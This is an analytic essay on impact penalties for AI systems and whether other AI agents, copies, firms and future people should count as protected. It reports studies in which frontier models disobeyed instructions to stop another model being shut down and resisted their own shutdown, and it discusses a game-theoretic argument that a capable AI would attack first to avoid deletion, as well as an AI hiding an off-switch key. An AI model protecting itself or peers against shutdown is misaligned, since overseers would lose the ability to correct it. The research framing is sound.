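Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AI agents some rights would make humans safer, whether or not the agents are conscious. They don't rely on moral arguments for AI rights because they think those arguments rest on unsettled philosophy and science, and that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice.

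Their argument concerns future AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and want different things. At present, companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will. A capable system with goals of its own would therefore expect its owner to shut it down, and would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other. The AI's payoff comes first:

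| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides would be better off at peace than at war. But each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein first consider basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans may still make the AI work for them, but the law limits how badly they can treat it. Suppose these limits move 1,500 from humans to the AI when the AI obeys and humans exploit it, so that the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. This equilibrium is peaceful but odd, because if humans became kinder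 and left the AI alone, it would do better by attacking them.

The result also depends heavily on the numbers. The transfer must exceed 1,000, or the AI will attack. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone. A transfer can meet both conditions if attacking an opponent who doesn't fight back is worth 5,000. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer is large enough for the AI and small enough for humans. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI may doubt that humans will keep respecting rights that require them to give something up every day, especially if humans expect AI systems to become more powerful and can still disable them now.

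Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. Each trade benefits both sides, so the value of peace grows as trading continues. In this game, once peace is worth more than 5,000 to each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. If the other payoffs stay the same, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that ignores an attacker still gets nothing. Peace therefore also depends on each side expecting the other to keep it. Trade works only as long as people have something to offer, which Salib and Goldstein think could remain true for a long time, even if AI systems become better than people at every task.

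The argument gives little support for adding AI agents to an impact penalty. A penalty on an AI agent's losses resembles a basic negative right, since it limits harm without creating anything to trade. The acting AI's owner can also remove the penalty in the next version, so another AI has little reason to rely on it. But once an AI agent holds property, a penalty could help enforce its property rights. If the agent has paid for an hour on a machine, the acting AI shouldn't take that hour, just as it shouldn't take an hour that B has booked.

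Protecting agents to gain their cooperation also calls for different weights from those of an inequality-averse rule. A designer who wants peace has most reason to protect agents that could do serious damage or have much to trade. An inequality-averse rule gives priority to agents with the fewest options, which usually can't do serious damage and have little to trade.

### Correction and shutdown

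The main safety objection to protecting AI agents is that people sometimes need to switch them off. Suppose a cleaning robot in the workshop starts scratching the benches, and its off switch is in a locked cabinet. If the acting AI unlocks the cabinet, people will switch the robot off. A, B and C will each gain 0.05, and the robot's attainable value will fall from 0.60 to 0.

If the robot counts as much as a person, a penalty on each agent's losses lowers the AI's reward by 0.60 for unlocking the cabinet. Unlocking it also lowers the sum of everyone's values, because the robot's loss of 0.60 outweighs the gain of 0.15, and it raises the sum only if the robot's weight is below 0.25. If losses are measured from the starting state, the AI loses reward even when A finds the cabinet key without help, so it has a reason to hide the key. An inaction baseline, which measures losses against what would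 have happened if the AI had done nothing, removes that reason but still penalizes the AI for helping.

Retraining raises a milder version of the problem. Retraining the robot to dust shelves instead of polishing floors counts as a loss if the penalty protects its present goal, but may not if the penalty protects its power to pursue many possible goals, because the robot can still move and clean as well as before. Switching the robot off removes its options under either measure.

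Some AI models already act to keep other models running. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models in situations where doing their assigned task properly could lead to another model's shutdown or deletion. The researchers told them only about past dealings with the other model and didn't ask them to protect it. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect it. They did so more often when it had been cooperative, but sometimes did so even when it had not. The models also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another model was present.

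The behaviour may depend on how researchers set up the tests. According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models protecting themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who worked on the eight-model study, told Fortune that her team's prompts didn't contain that language.

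*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication with five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. The replication was too small to confirm the size of the effect, and the results for one model differed considerably from the original ones. It also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the models protected the employee about as much as they had protected an AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the original researchers' suggestion that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AI systems. The replication favours the first explanation, though it didn't examine what happens inside the models.

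None of these models had an impact penalty, so the experiments don't show what a penalty would do. But they suggest that a designer who rewards an AI for preserving other AI agents' options may strengthen a tendency it already has. If that tendency comes from a general aversion to harm, leaving AI agents off the list of protected agents might not prevent it, because a model trained to protect people's options could come to do the same for other AI agents. Researchers could test this by training a model to be considerate only towards people and then asking it to help shut down another model.

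### Ways to limit the conflict

The simplest option is to give AI agents a weight of zero. In a weighted sum, this is equivalent to removing them. But in the worst-off formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a caring coefficient of 0 makes the cleaning robot's value 0. If everyone else's values are positive, the robot's is always the lowest, so every plan scores 0 and the AI has no reason to protect anyone. The designer has to remove the robot from the list instead.

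Even if AI agents don't count, the acting AI can't damage them freely, because an owner who would lose a useful robot still counts. But a system that has interests gets no protection if it has no owner who cares about them.

The designer could also put AI agents in a lower tier. The acting AI would first compare plans by their effects on people, and consider other AI agents only if those effects were equal. Exact ties are rare when values are decimals, so the designer would probably treat small differences as ties. Suppose any difference of less than 0.01 in people's total counts as a tie. The AI could then take 0.008 from people at each decision to help another AI agent, and after 50 decisions people would have lost 0.40. A limit on the total loss over all decisions would prevent this, but the AI would have to keep a record of what it had taken.

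The lower tier also needs an exception for correction. If people gain nothing measurable from switching off a robot that they merely distrust, switching it off and leaving it on tie for people, so the robot's loss decides between them. To avoid this, the designer could ignore any loss that results from an authorised person correcting or switching off an AI agent. This doesn't let A switch off an assistant that B depends on, because B's loss still counts. But the acting AI would need to know who has authority over each agent, which may be as difficult as knowing whose instructions to follow.

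The designer could also protect an AI agent's interests without protecting its power. The acting AI might avoid causing states that are bad for the agent, if anyone can identify them, while giving no weight to how long the agent runs or how much it controls. This would not work for every interest. For example, an agent's right not to have its goals changed without consent, which Salib and Goldstein list as a possible negative right, conflicts directly with correcting the agent.

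Keeping a model's weights after shutdown conflicts much less, because people can restart the model if they find they were wrong to stop it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a model that can resume the same work after ten steps keeps about 35% of its attainable value, and a deleted model keeps none. The stored weights must be secure, especially if people shut the model down because it was dangerous.

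### Thousands of copies

Unlike people, an AI model can be copied, and a company can run many copies at once. Suppose an action lowers the power of each of ten people by 0.3 and raises each copy's by 0.01. The people lose 3 in total, so the plain sum rises if there are more than 300 copies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents had been running at once on one of its internal platforms. With that many copies, the sum would rise if each gained slightly more than 0.0001, so the copies could outweigh the people without any of them gaining as much as a utility monster would.

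Long and colleagues explain that the number of AI agents could rise quickly because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Once a developer has trained a model, the same computers can run a great many copies. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that mass-produced digital minds might together gain a great deal from modest resources. They think that ignoring these minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

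Other rules don't reliably solve the problem:

- **The product** can be even easier to sway. If the ten people start at 0.80 and each copy at 0.50, it approves the action with 238 copies.
- **A penalty on each agent's losses** ignores the copies' gains but counts their losses. If an action helps ten people a great deal and costs each of 30,000 copies 0.001, the penalty is 30.
- **The worst-off rule** ignores numbers, but a single copy can capture it. A company could start a copy with no tools or network access, and any acting AI that could help it would have to put it ahead of everyone else.

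Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the most weight to agents with little power, but it also adds up everyone's terms. Suppose a designer applied it to ten people with 5 bits of power each and 30,000 copies with 10 bits each. At ξ = 1, the people's terms add up to 0.31 and the copies' to 29.3. Giving every copy another 0.1 bits lowers the sum by about 2.0, while cutting every person from 5 bits to 3 raises it by only 0.9. Under the formula, the AI should therefore take three-quarters of each person's options to give each copy about 7% more. At ξ = 2 it should not, because a higher ξ gives even less weight to agents with more power. If the copies had less power than the people, raising ξ would make things worse for the people.

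Weighting each copy by its probability of moral status doesn't remove the effect of numbers either. At a probability of 1%, 30,000 copies count as much as 300 people. The copies are nearly identical, so probably either all of them have interests or none do. An AI that sacrifices 200 people for them would have a 1% chance of helping 30,000 moral patients and a 99% chance of helping nobody.

The designer could instead give all copies of a model a fixed total weight. If 30,000 copies share the weight of one person, their gains of 0.01 each add up to 0.01, far less than the ten people's loss of 3. Starting more copies then brings no extra influence. However, a company could retrain each copy slightly and claim that it had 30,000 different models. And if each copy does have interests, harming all of them would count only as much as harming one person.

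A designer could also count skills instead of agents. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a version where the acting AI tries to end in a state where other agents can still start using the skills they have. If the designer lists each skill once, a thousand copies with the same skill add nothing to the list. But ten people who can all bake also count only once, so the AI could stop nine of them from baking without penalty.

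Copying also makes the problem of Cohen's locked room worse. If any one of 30,000 copies could use an idle computer and the designer measures the copies one at a time, the computer counts 30,000 times. Taking it for human use would then look like an enormous loss, although only one copy could have used it.

### When the population changes

The list of agents changes even without AI copies, because people are born and die. Most of the formulas assume a fixed list and can give strange results when it grows or shrinks. The table starts with two people who have 1 bit of power each, then adds a third without changing what the first two can do. The second row uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, but they don't report these figures, which were calculated separately.

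| | Two people | Add someone with 0 bits | Add someone with 1 bit | Add someone with 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Heitzig and Potham | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.17 |
| Average bits | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Lowest bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, total power falls when anyone with finite power arrives, even though nobody has lost anything, because each new person adds to the sum of disempowerment. If a third person arrived with 1 bit, the score would stay at 0 only if the first two each rose to 2 bits, which means having twice as many options as before.

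An AI with this objective would therefore have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham's suggested limit on falls in total power has the same problem. If the list includes everyone alive, an AI that helps to run a maternity ward could break the limit by helping babies to be born safely.

Removing dead people from the list creates a worse incentive. If a third person with 1 bit dies and is removed, the score rises from −0.58 to 0. If everyone dies, the sum is zero and the score is infinite. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using a fixed set of humans in their model, so a dead person stays on the list with almost no power and adds about 1 to the sum. They expect questions of population ethics (how to compare outcomes in which different people exist) to arise in very large settings.

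Averaging removes the reason to prevent births in general. If the designer divides the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula by the number of people before taking the logarithm, the score is 1 for either two or three people with 1 bit each. But the average rises when someone with little power leaves. Three people with 3, 3 and 1 bits score 2, and the first two score 3 without the third. An average would also let a company hide people's losses by adding many powerful AI copies to the list of those counted.

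Plain sums have the opposite fault of rewarding an AI for adding agents. Two people with a value of 0.50 each have a total of 1.00. If the AI brings in a third and leaves all three with 0.40, the total rises to 1.20, although both original people have lost. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the extreme case in 1984 and called it the repugnant conclusion. A sum of welfare can rank an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are very good. Because AI agents are easy to copy, an acting AI could pursue such a total much faster than human births would allow.

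A fixed list solves some of these problems. If the list includes only the people alive when the AI starts work, and those who die stay on it, the AI can't improve its score by creating or removing agents. This is reasonable for an AI that rearranges a workshop in an afternoon, but much less so for one that manages a reservoir for 80 years, because by the end most of the people who need the water would not be on the list.

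Including future people is difficult if the penalty compares each person with a baseline. Parfit also pointed out that many choices affect which people will exist. If an AI plans a city's railways, its routes will influence who meets whom and when they have children. After enough time, nobody alive under one plan would have been born under another. A penalty on each person's losses would then be zero for these people, however badly they live, because none of them would have existed under the baseline.

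The designer could instead guarantee a minimum to whoever is alive in the future. This avoids comparing a person with a situation in which they don't exist. An AI could still reduce the number of people below the minimum by causing fewer births. To remove that incentive, the designer could predict how many people would be alive if the AI did nothing, and use that number to judge every plan. The AI would then gain nothing by changing the number of births, but it also wouldn't account for overcrowding that its own plan caused. The same method works for AI copies if the designer uses the number that would have existed without the acting AI.

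### Firms, states and other groups

Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives private rights to corporations, which are non-human agents with their own goals. A firm can own property, make contracts and sue. An acting AI can respect these rights without treating the firm as a protected agent. For example, it can leave a firm's van alone because taking the van would be theft, while the penalty counts only what the owners, employees and customers lose. A designer can likewise let an AI agent hold property without adding the agent's abilities to anyone's total.

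Listing firms alongside people brings back double counting. Suppose three people own a bakery, and losing an oven costs each of them 0.10. If the bakery is also listed and loses 0.30, the total damage is counted as 0.60. The owners could increase that total further by dividing the business into several companies that share the oven. Founding a company is slower than copying an AI model, but it changes the total in the same way.

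Leaving groups out also causes a problem, because some abilities belong to no single member. Suppose a club of ten can change its rules if six members vote for the change. If everyone else's votes are fixed and the result isn't close, no member can change the rules alone. An AI could then abolish voting without changing any member's measured ability, even though the members together would lose control of their club. The designer could add an entry for the club that covers only what its members can do together but not alone. This would protect the vote without counting the members' other abilities again.

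States need more care, because their goals often concern what other people may do. A town's ability to hold elections and repair its roads is largely its residents' ability to do these things together, but a government's ability to read everyone's letters gives it power over the people who write them. If the AI protects every ability a government has, helping residents encrypt their letters counts as a harm. The designer therefore has to decide which collective abilities to protect, just as they have to decide how to treat one person's wish to control another.

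Protecting firms can also indirectly protect AI agents that were meant to be excluded. If a company has no employees and AI agents do all its work, protecting the company's ability to operate means keeping those agents running. A designer who wants people to still be able to switch the agents off would have to count the owners' losses instead of the company's.
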